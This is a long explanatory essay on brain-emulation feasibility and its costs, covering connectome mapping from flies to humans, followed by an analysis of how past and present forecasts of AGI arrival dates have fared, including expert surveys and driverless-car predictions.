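As early as 1971, the worm's mappers hoped to automate the tracing. The biologist Gerry Rubin, then a graduate student at their laboratory, recalls in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that they bought a giant computer for the job, but realised after about two years that it was nowhere near powerful enough and turned to the coloured pens.

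Machine learning eventually made the plan work. As *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity* explains, people first colour in every cell in some sample images. A neural network learns from these to identify which pixels lie on the boundary between two cells. Software then fills in the spaces between the boundaries and joins the pieces into neurons.

The software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into several fragments, so the neuron loses some of its connections. A merge joins parts of different neurons, which gives the model a cell that never existed. Schons reports that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more because it is much larger and has many more branches. At those rates, one person would need about 29 working years to proofread the 139,255 neurons of the female fly's brain, and about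 1.4 million working years for the 70 million neurons of a mouse's brain.

Long axons are especially hard to trace without error. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain's Mysterious "Blue Place" and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* describes neurons in the mouse brainstem whose axons average 35 centimetres, counting all their branches. To have a 90% chance of tracing such an axon without a mistake, a program could make only about one error in every 3.3 metres. Most neurons are easier to trace, but an emulation needs the difficult ones too.

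### Flies, fish and cubic millimetres

These are the main recent datasets:

| Sample | Published | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 16,000 | Mostly not done |
| Female fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 | Complete |
| Mouse visual cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2025 | About 84,000 | Partial |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | Complete |
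| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | Map unfinished | 70,000 recorded | Under way |

In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, judged by the methods of his day that mapping the anatomy and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain could not be done, writing that "it is no use asking for the impossible". A team did it for a mouse 46 years later, and The New York Times (2025) quoted his remark in its coverage.

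The mouse project took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, and produced 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes) of data. The wiring diagram is still unfinished. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports 1,046,656 proofreading edits by September 2024, but the proofreaders concentrated on cells that particular studies needed, so some neurons are far more complete than others. Proofreading also cannot recover the parts of axons that lie outside the scanned block of tissue.

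The human sample that Google and Harvard published in *Science* has the same limits. Jain (2024), in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, describes it as a reconstruction of a small piece of the brain, and even that piece took 1.4 petabytes of data. Schons considers most millimetre-scale samples from larger brains unusable for modelling until someone proofreads them.

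Researchers have mapped the whole brains of a female and a male fly. The female's brain required 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). For the male, researchers cut the brain and nerve cord into 66 pieces. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that seven electron microscopes ran for a year, scanning the surface of each piece and shaving off a layer about a ten-thousandth as thick as a human hair before the next scan. A generative AI model then filled in the small gaps where the pieces met. This makes tracing easier, but the filled-in tissue is a guess, and a bad guess could join the wrong axons.

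The whole project took about four years, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. UKRI gives 124 million connections rather than 300 million, probably because the two sources were counting different things. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the finished paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, in *Cell* in September. Because the map includes the nerve cord, a model built on it could in principle do without much of the ready-made walking machinery in Eon's virtual fly.

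An earlier version of the paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), describes the neurons as fully proofread, but some loose fragments remained. In *Autoproof* (2025), researchers ran an automatic proofreader on a million leftover fragments that nobody had examined. It proposed about 200,000 joins that were accurate enough to accept without a human check, which raised the completeness of the map's connections by 1.3 percentage points. On more routine corrections, the same approach found 90% of the joins with 20% of the effort.

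The zebrafish project may matter most for emulation, because it combines data on activity and wiring from one animal. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a single larva while it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons puts the cost of the datasets at more than $10 million since 2019 and says the team expected a full map in 2026. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* still described the company's work on fish and mice as ongoing.

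Nobody has published a synapse-level map of a whole mouse brain. A whole brain is about 500 times the size of the cubic-millimetre sample already mapped, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. The American programme BRAIN CONNECTS aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to scan the rest by 2033. A new atlas of the mouse's motor cortex, reported by Liu (2026) in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成*, combines 547 tracing experiments to show where 16 subregions send their signals. It maps pathways between regions but doesn't show individual synapses.

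Some researchers have goals other than mapping bigger brains. Davi Bock, whose laboratory imaged the female fly's brain, now has a $19 million plan to make many smaller maps for researchers who lack the equipment. This should be good for biology, but it won't do much to speed up the mapping of a mouse or human brain.

### The cost per neuron

The first worm map cost about $16,500 a neuron, or about $5 million in all. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent zebrafish projects at roughly $100 a neuron. Schons gives about the same figure for flies, and about $1,000 a neuron for proofreading alone in rodents. The table applies these prices to whole brains, on the assumption that a human neuron would cost as much to proofread as a mouse neuron.

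| Brain | Recent price per neuron | Whole brain at that price | Price needed for a $1 billion project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | $100 | $14 million | – |
| Mouse | $1,000, proofreading only | $70 billion | About $10 |
| Human | $1,000, proofreading only | $86 trillion | About $0.01 |

From the worm to the recent small animals, the price fell 165-fold in about 40 years, halving roughly every five and a half years. At that pace, it would take about 36 more years to reach $10 and 90 to reach one cent. But the price is hard to forecast in either direction, because the trend is based on only two points, from different species, and a single improvement in software can lower the price more than decades of the trend would.

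### The $100 million mouse

According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a complete mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, produce 500 petabytes of images, and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Schons remembers finding the idea of brain emulation absurd when he saw these numbers.

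He now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million. That estimate depends on three techniques, each meant to reduce a different part of the cost.

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, reduces the need for proofreading. It proposes ways to join the fragments of a neuron and scores how much each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. Its developers trained it on thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. On a volume of mouse cortex, it cut errors in tracing axons about tenfold, and its developers estimate that it would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster.

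Expansion microscopy uses an ordinary light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Researchers infuse fixed tissue with a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the gel swell and pull the tissue's molecules apart. If the tissue expands twentyfold in each direction, details 10 nm apart move to 200 nm apart, where a light microscope can distinguish them. Light microscopes are cheaper and show colour, so researchers can use fluorescent labels to identify particular receptors and transmitters. This would supply some of the information about the sign and strength of synapses that an electron-microscope map lacks. However, the tissue's volume grows 8,000-fold, so half a cubic centimetre of mouse brain becomes four litres.

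Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. The non-profit laboratory E11 Bio makes each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins, then stains the proteins in different colours. If each of 10 proteins has an even chance of being present, two neurons have a 1 in 1,024 chance of sharing a combination. With 20 proteins, the chance is about one in a million. Software that finds the same barcode on both sides of a break can safely join the fragments. E11 Bio (2024) previewed the method, called PRISM, on part of a mouse's hippocampus, and released it in October 2025.

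If PATHFINDER's full saving applied to the whole brain, Wellcome's proofreading bill would fall sharply, to between $80 million and $250 million. Electron microscopy would add $200–300 million, bringing the total to roughly $300–550 million, still well above the $100 million goal.

Judging by two other figures, a lot of human work would remain. Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If those are hours of assisted human proofreading, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. In April 2026 Google Research announced that adding artificial neuron shapes to its training data had reduced reconstruction errors by 4.4%, and that this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years, which would cost $180 million at $50,000 per person-year.

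So $100 million is plausible only if expansion microscopy makes imaging much cheaper and barcodes remove most of the remaining proofreading. Nobody has yet combined the techniques on anything close to a whole mouse brain. PATHFINDER's result comes from electron-microscope images, and its savings may not carry over to expanded tissue. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons assumes that proofreading will be basically automatic and still estimates that the first mouse would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions. That estimate seems more defensible, though it is still far below the one Wellcome made only three years earlier.

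### Scaling up to a human brain

Scanning a whole human brain with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 nm on each side would produce about 1.2 million petabytes of data, at one byte per voxel. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ such voxels, which is one petabyte, and a human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The same calculation for a mouse brain gives 500 petabytes, which agrees with Wellcome's figure.

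An electron microscope running continuously at 200 million voxels a second would image about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ voxels a year. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 80 microscope-years and a human brain about 190,000. Wellcome's plan to use 20 microscopes for five years amounts to 100 microscope-years for a mouse brain, which scales up to 240,000 for a human brain. If Wellcome's imaging costs also rose in proportion to volume, imaging a human brain would cost $480–720 billion.

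Schons gets about $100 billion for a first human map by multiplying the cost of mapping a mouse brain by 1,000. This is close to the ratio of neurons, but imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Viren Jain, who leads the connectomics work at Google, told BetaNews that mapping a whole human brain with the methods of the time "might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years". Based on the figures above, the cost would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

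Proofreading scales even worse. At PATHFINDER's rate, a human brain would take about nine million person-years to proofread. Automating 99% of the work and paying people to do the rest may be enough for a mouse brain, but software has to do practically all of it for a human brain.

Barcodes also pose a problem in people that they don't in mice. Neurons have to make the marker proteins themselves, so researchers must deliver the genes while the animal is alive. Reaching nearly every neuron in a person would require extensive gene therapy before death, and the method can't help with brains that are already preserved.

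### Recording from living brains

None of these methods can scan a living brain. An electron beam passes through only a very thin layer of tissue, and most electron microscopes work in a vacuum. For expansion, technicians must break down the tissue's structure so that it can swell. Light passes through living brain but scatters, so a microscope cannot pick out single cells beyond a depth of about a millimetre. Magnetic scanners reach the whole brain, but their images are far too coarse. Kurzweil's nanobots were meant to get round this problem.

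Laboratories record the activity of living neurons mainly in two ways. One is to insert fine electrodes, which detect individual spikes from up to several thousand neurons at once but damage the tissue on the way in. The other, calcium imaging, is to engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film them through a microscope. Calcium imaging can cover nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which is tiny and transparent, or about a million neurons near the surface of a mouse's cortex. However, at about 20 readings a second, it is too slow to separate spikes that come close together.

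Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no method has captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Even in a worm with only 302 neurons, the best recordings made while it moves freely cover less than a third of them, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second.

The million-neuron mouse recordings produce about 20 million readings a second. A whole human brain would require 860,000 times as many, and a whole mouse brain 700 times as many.

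In the 1980s, researchers could record about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second in total. That rate has risen about 20,000-fold in 40 years, doubling every 2.8 years. (Schons writes that it rose 1,000-fold, but his figures imply 20,000-fold.) Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about a hundredfold gain since 2008, which implies nearly the same pace. If that pace continued, recordings would cover a whole mouse brain in the early 2050s and a whole human brain around 2080.

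Even those dates may be too early. Filming more cells near the surface could raise the rate without helping to record those several centimetres down. Schons accepts that complete recordings of mammalian brains will remain infeasible in the near term. He expects modellers of large brains to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, which laboratories can measure in dead tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom had the same hope in 2008. Schons calls the approach speculative, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as unsolved.

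### Current dates for an emulation

Schons starts with animals that have fewer than a million neurons. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish could arrive within three to eight years, given roughly $100 million to record and scan many animals. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

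He calls these numbers optimistic and gives them very wide error bars. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay human emulation until the late 2090s. All of the stated uncertainty is toward later dates, so the late 2040s should not be read as his central estimate. Adding just 20 years gives the late 2060s, close to the median of 2064 in Sandberg's 2014 model.

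The human date looks early for other reasons too. It comes about thirty years before recordings would cover a human brain on the present trend, so it depends heavily on inferring activity from dead tissue. The budget of tens of billions of dollars is less than the $100 billion Schons estimates for the first human map alone, so it would be enough only if scanning became several times cheaper again.

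Schons is also predicting less than most people mean by uploading. He expects the first emulations to be composites of data from many individuals, like Blue Brain's rat cortex, without any particular person's memories or personality.

### How far AI could speed it up

Schons doubts that AI will transform the rest of the project as it has transformed segmentation, although that would be a reasonable forecast. He argues that the work is a long chain of dependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue and can go no faster than the chemistry allows. If laboratory work accounts for a quarter of the total time, even infinitely fast AI can't make the project more than four times as fast.

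Even if AI systems could immediately solve every software and design problem, they would still need data on how neurons change as they learn, and human neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature. Engineers would also want to emulate some mice first. Scanning destroys the brain, so if they later found that they had failed to label an important protein, they couldn't go back and label it. Training, scanning and testing a mouse might take two months at best, and it would be rash to do this only once.

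Fixing, swelling and staining the tissue of a human brain would take weeks, however much equipment was available. More machines would speed up the imaging, but at today's speeds, finishing in one year would take about 190,000 electron microscopes, and finishing in three months would take about 760,000. Better instruments could greatly reduce those numbers, but they have not been built yet.

Two months for the neurons, four for two rounds of mice and three for the scan add up to nine months if everything works the first time, but a year or more seems a more realistic minimum. These durations are rough guesses, and the one for testing may be the most optimistic, because to find out whether an emulation still behaves like the original animal after six months, researchers have to keep and watch the animal's trained littermates for that long.

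A year is much shorter than Schons's two decades, so very capable AI could make emulation arrive much sooner. But an AI that could do all the intellectual work of this project would already be an AGI by most definitions. Emulation would then arrive after AGI and would no longer determine when a singularity could begin.

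## What studies of past AI forecasts found, 2012–2026

If AGI arrives before brain emulation, then forecasts of AGI are the ones that matter for a singularity. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute, a Californian research organisation. Many were plans, conditional scenarios or arguments that AI was impossible, and only 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

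### One date for each forecast

The 95 forecasters had expressed themselves in many different ways, so Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year:

- For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded it down.
- For a year with a 50% probability attached, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If someone predicted only a slightly weaker AI, or only a superhuman one, he used that date unchanged, because the collection had about as many of one as of the other.

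He also had to interpret phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a deadline.

These rules discard a lot of information. Armstrong's rule turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into the single year 2017, which doesn't show that he allowed more than a decade either way.

The resulting dates varied widely. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, and seven of the 95 forecasts gave dates after 2100. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 forecasts labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). The fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had brought no detectable benefit.

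A cynical explanation for the cluster is that researchers prefer dates about twenty years away, which are close enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to hold them to. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster only weak evidence of such a preference. That seems right, since twenty is also a round number and the midpoint of a forecast of 10 to 30 years.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine had proposed in 2007. It holds that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. For 55 forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster was likely to live. Twelve of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, not much more than the roughly 17% expected if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty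 years before and after it. This counts against the law, but it doesn't rule out that forecasters prefer to be alive when AI arrives.

### A misread spreadsheet and a narrow sample

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have columns for how the forecaster had arrived at the date, and one of these, "expert authority", applied to 62 forecasts and not to the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala had given exactly these numbers for experts and non-experts, and they agreed that they had apparently misread the column. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computing costs could therefore have been counted as a non-expert.

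When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation instead, futurists and people working specifically on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. This undermines the claim, which Armstrong and colleagues had repeated in 2014, that different groups of forecasters make similar predictions, though it doesn't show that either group was more accurate. The misread column doesn't affect the findings on the wide disagreement among forecasts or the Maes–Garreau law.

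Muehlhauser found another problem when he examined 65 individual forecasts from the collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (He counts another 29 as "other", which would bring the total to 75 and the share down to 61%, so one of his numbers must be wrong.)

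Kruel's interviewees were varied, including a Fields medallist and a historian, but they answered similar questions within about a year of each other. The searchers also moved in the same circles as many of the people they found. They worked with the institute that had created the forum where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and one of the institute's founders was among the 1990s futurists. People who knew the machine-learning community better might have found quite different dates. A popular answer in this collection may therefore reflect what one social network believed, and Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from the collection.

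### Why expert judgement is weak here

There are good reasons to distrust the dates experts give for AGI, even without the collection. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeatedly face similar problems and soon learn whether they were right. Experts also do better when they can break a problem into parts and check their judgement against objective analysis.

Someone who forecasts the next day's rain can check 365 forecasts a year, but someone who forecasts AGI twenty years ahead can check at most two in a forty-year career, the second at retirement. AGI has never arrived, so forecasters also have no earlier cases to practise on.

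Disagreement among experts is a reason to doubt their forecasts. If training and experience led people to the right date, people with the same training and experience should give similar dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, finds that colleagues at the same organisations often look at the same data and disagree sharply about timing.

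The accuracy of a forecast also depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes labour and money, from insight, which takes new ideas. People can often predict grind quite well if they aren't working on the project themselves. Projected release dates for video games tend to be optimistic but not absurd, even though making a game takes plenty of creative work. Mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, although they at least know exactly what has to be proved. A forecaster who calculates a date for AGI from the price of computing is treating it as grind, and needs some argument that no further insights are necessary.

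Armstrong and Sotala recommend explicit models, because simple formulas often predict better than the experts who supplied the criteria for them. Sandberg's model of brain emulation, which estimates hardware, scanning and neuroscience separately, follows this advice more closely than a single guess would. But the assumptions behind a model that only extends a trend can be hard to see. To test such a model, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone differently in some way the model doesn't account for, and asking whether its forecast would still make sense.

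Robin Hanson extrapolated the timing of an AI revolution from the timing of earlier upheavals such as farming and industry. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution might have come much later, and the same method would have given a different date for AI. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depends less on such accidents of history. It would probably have held in most histories with a market economy and no great catastrophe.

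### Proposed causes of optimism

To explain why so many early researchers were too optimistic, people have looked for errors that specifically make predicted dates too early. Poor judgement alone would produce dates that are too late just as often.

The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, has the best experimental support. In a 1994 study by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted that finishing their theses would take about 34 days on average, but it took about 55. Fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. People who estimated how long someone else would take did not show the same optimism.

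This fits Simon and Minsky, who were forecasting their own field. It would also fit AI Impacts' finding that people working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it, which would produce the same difference. The experiments involved tasks that lasted days or weeks and were one person's responsibility. Nobody has shown that the effect also occurs when people forecast a whole field's progress over several decades.

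In a 2017 essay, Rodney Brooks listed seven errors people make when predicting AI. He thought people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, credit imagined future machines with unlimited powers, and extend exponential curves that will flatten. When a machine performs a task, they assume it has the wider competence of a person who can do the same. Words such as "learn" mislead them because they cover many different abilities. They also picture one invention arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, and forget how slowly industries replace their equipment.

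The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies in 2021. The first is treating progress on a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence, which is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. The second is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, the mistake behind Moravec's paradox. The third is describing programs with words like "understand" that presuppose the ability in question. The fourth is assuming that intelligence needs only a brain and not a body.

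Both lists are plausible, and earlier sections contain examples of most of the errors. But Brooks and Mitchell argued from examples and didn't measure whether forecasters who make these errors do worse than those who don't. Past forecasts of when AGI would arrive can't be used to test this, because every predicted date that has passed was wrong, which leaves no successful forecasts for comparison. A proper test would need forecasts of narrower milestones, and judges who marked these errors in each forecast before learning how it turned out.

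A forecaster may also trust an exponential curve too much and still predict too late a date because of some other mistake. Brooks's remark about the short and long run is consistent with both forecasts that are too early and forecasts that are too late, so almost any result would fit it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

A survey avoids some of the problems of a collection, because it also reaches people who would never publish a forecast. AI Impacts has been asking researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. Its main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and it combines the answers to find the year by which the chance reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announced the results of the fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the dates:

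| Survey taken | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, in which new respondents put the date at 2060. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date moved more than a decade earlier. The release of ChatGPT probably explains much of this change, since the October 2023 survey was the first after it.

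The predicted wait for AI fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, which contradicts the idea that forecasts always put AI twenty years away. The answers from 2023 and 2024 fall within the range that was common in the 2012 collection, but those from 2016 and 2022 were well outside it.

The 2042 date comes from answers given in December 2024, so it doesn't reflect any progress made in the 21 months before publication. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Differences in response rates may have biased the sample less, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) found that most groups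 had responded at similar rates in 2023.

AI Impacts has to process the answers before it can give a single date. Each respondent supplies three points, such as the years by which the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. An analyst then fits a curve to each person's points and combines the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 30% and 15% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 45%, so the 50% date should fall soon after 2040, but the median is only 30%. In the 2016 survey, the combined curve put the automation of all occupations about 120 years away, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years.

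The 2016 respondents were also doubtful about an intelligence explosion. 29% thought the argument for one was more likely than not to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. So a researcher who expects HLMI by 2042 may not expect a singularity soon afterwards.

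### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column of the survey table comes from a question that applies the same standard to occupations, so the two questions should have had nearly the same answer.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do everything a surgeon does can work as a surgeon. Once machines can do all tasks, they can do all occupations, so the forecast date for all occupations shouldn't be much later than the date for all tasks. It was 56 years later in the December 2024 survey and 69 years later in the October 2023 survey.

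Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected the world to have machines that do everything better than people and then leave those machines idle for generations. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by reading the question about occupations as one about economic deployment. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether employers would adopt it, so that explanation works only if many respondents ignored the instruction.

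A more likely cause is what the questions led respondents to think about. Before answering about all occupations, they considered several particular jobs and tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has considered "every task" in the abstract. This is only a guess, and according to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

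A smaller change of wording also affects the forecasts. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI by a certain year tend to give later dates than those asked for the year in which HLMI reaches a certain probability. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such changes at ten to fifteen years, which is more than the five-year move from 2047 to 2042. The trend is still more informative than any single date, because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical, and both dates have become much earlier since 2022.

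### Whether old errors predict new ones

Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its arrival can be proved wrong only by being too early. This is a problem for the usual argument that today's forecasts are probably too early because past ones were.

Suppose five people each named a year for AGI in 2000, and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. The last two columns show how their forecasts would turn out in two possible futures:

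| Year named | Result at the end of 2026 | If AGI arrives in 2028 | If AGI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| 2020 | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| 2030 | Undecided | Too late | Too early |
| 2040 | Undecided | Too late | Too early |
| 2060 | Undecided | Too late | Too late |

By the end of 2026, two of the five forecasts have failed, both because they predicted AGI too early. Most of the five will prove too late if AGI arrives in 2028, and most will prove too early if it arrives in 2045. The failures so far are the same in both cases, so an observer can't use them to tell whether the undecided forecasts will prove too early or too late.

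By 1996, every forecast of a computer world chess champion whose date had passed had been too early, including Simon's. Those failures were a poor guide to the remaining forecasts, because a computer beat the world champion in 1997. The 15 failed forecasts in the 2012 collection are likewise weak evidence about forecasts whose dates had not yet passed. A forecast made in 1990 for 2040, for example, could not have been among the 15.

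The record contains some evidence of bias in the share of a whole group's predicted dates that have passed, provided the group wasn't selected for its optimism. In Michie's 1972 survey, 59% of the computer scientists chose periods that had ended by 2022, so most of them were too early. This is a fair reason to distrust forecasters who reason as people did in 1972, by extending a few successes on small problems to intelligence in general, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who uses a different method and has far more evidence.

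The direction in which people revise their dates is another clue to whether their forecasts were too early or too late. Good moved his date from 1978 to about 1994 as the years went by, as forecasters do when they have been too early. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys moved theirs earlier, from 2061 to 2042, so they came to see their previous dates as too late. They may have overreacted to a few impressive chatbots. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it, but the people behind all three were watching the same products, so these sources aren't really independent.

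Near-term forecasts give better evidence because they can miss in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for instance, includes forecasts for the end of the same year. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

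Some detailed forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped write, in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. By early 2026, measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised this figure to 75%, at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. This error is small compared with those of Simon and Minsky, who were wrong by decades, but the scenario's most difficult steps were still to come.

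Most recent short-range forecasts were too late, so the simple inference fails for them. This doesn't show that today's dates for AGI are also too late, because progress on measurable tasks could continue while some other requirement delays AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that too few forecasts have been resolved so far to tell how well anyone's probabilities match events. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala advised being much less certain about any date, which applies to late dates as much as to early ones.

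Some current forecasts will be tested soon. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning AI good enough for a company to prefer it to all of its human researchers. By 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, he and his co-authors all expected one to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown by AI companies or governments.

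## Forecasts tested by deep learning, 2012–2026

After a deep neural network won an image-recognition contest in 2012, people began to predict when machines would take over particular jobs or pass particular tests. Many of those dates have passed, and some of the forecasts were too early and others too late. Driverless cars spread much more slowly than their makers promised, and hospitals still can't hire enough radiologists. But machines mastered difficult mathematics years before most forecasters expected.

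### Driverless cars

In 2011 Google promised that its self-driving cars would be able to "drive anywhere a car can legally drive". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Google Self-Driving Car Will Be Ready Soon for Some*, people generally took this to mean within about five years. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driving licence. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, an essay from May 2019, and the Center for Automotive Research's *Autonomous Vehicles* list other promises from the same years:

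| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2017 | People can sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Missed |
| Mary Barra, General Motors, 2017 | A "commercial fleet at scale" in 2019 | Missed; GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
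| Elon Musk, April 2019 | A million Teslas in 2020 that need no one's attention | Missed |

Brooks answered the last of these forecasts by correctly predicting that at the end of 2020 no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying members of the public on ordinary streets without a safety driver.

By then Urmson was running a start-up, Aurora, and had become more cautious. In the April 2019 interview *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars*, he expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. People usually quote only the second part, as a forecast that driverless cars were 30 to 50 years away. Two months later, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he put the first stage at a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles. That was about right, since in May 2024 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was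 selling about 50,000 driverless rides a week with several hundred cars. He was less accurate in other interviews from the same period, where he expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years.

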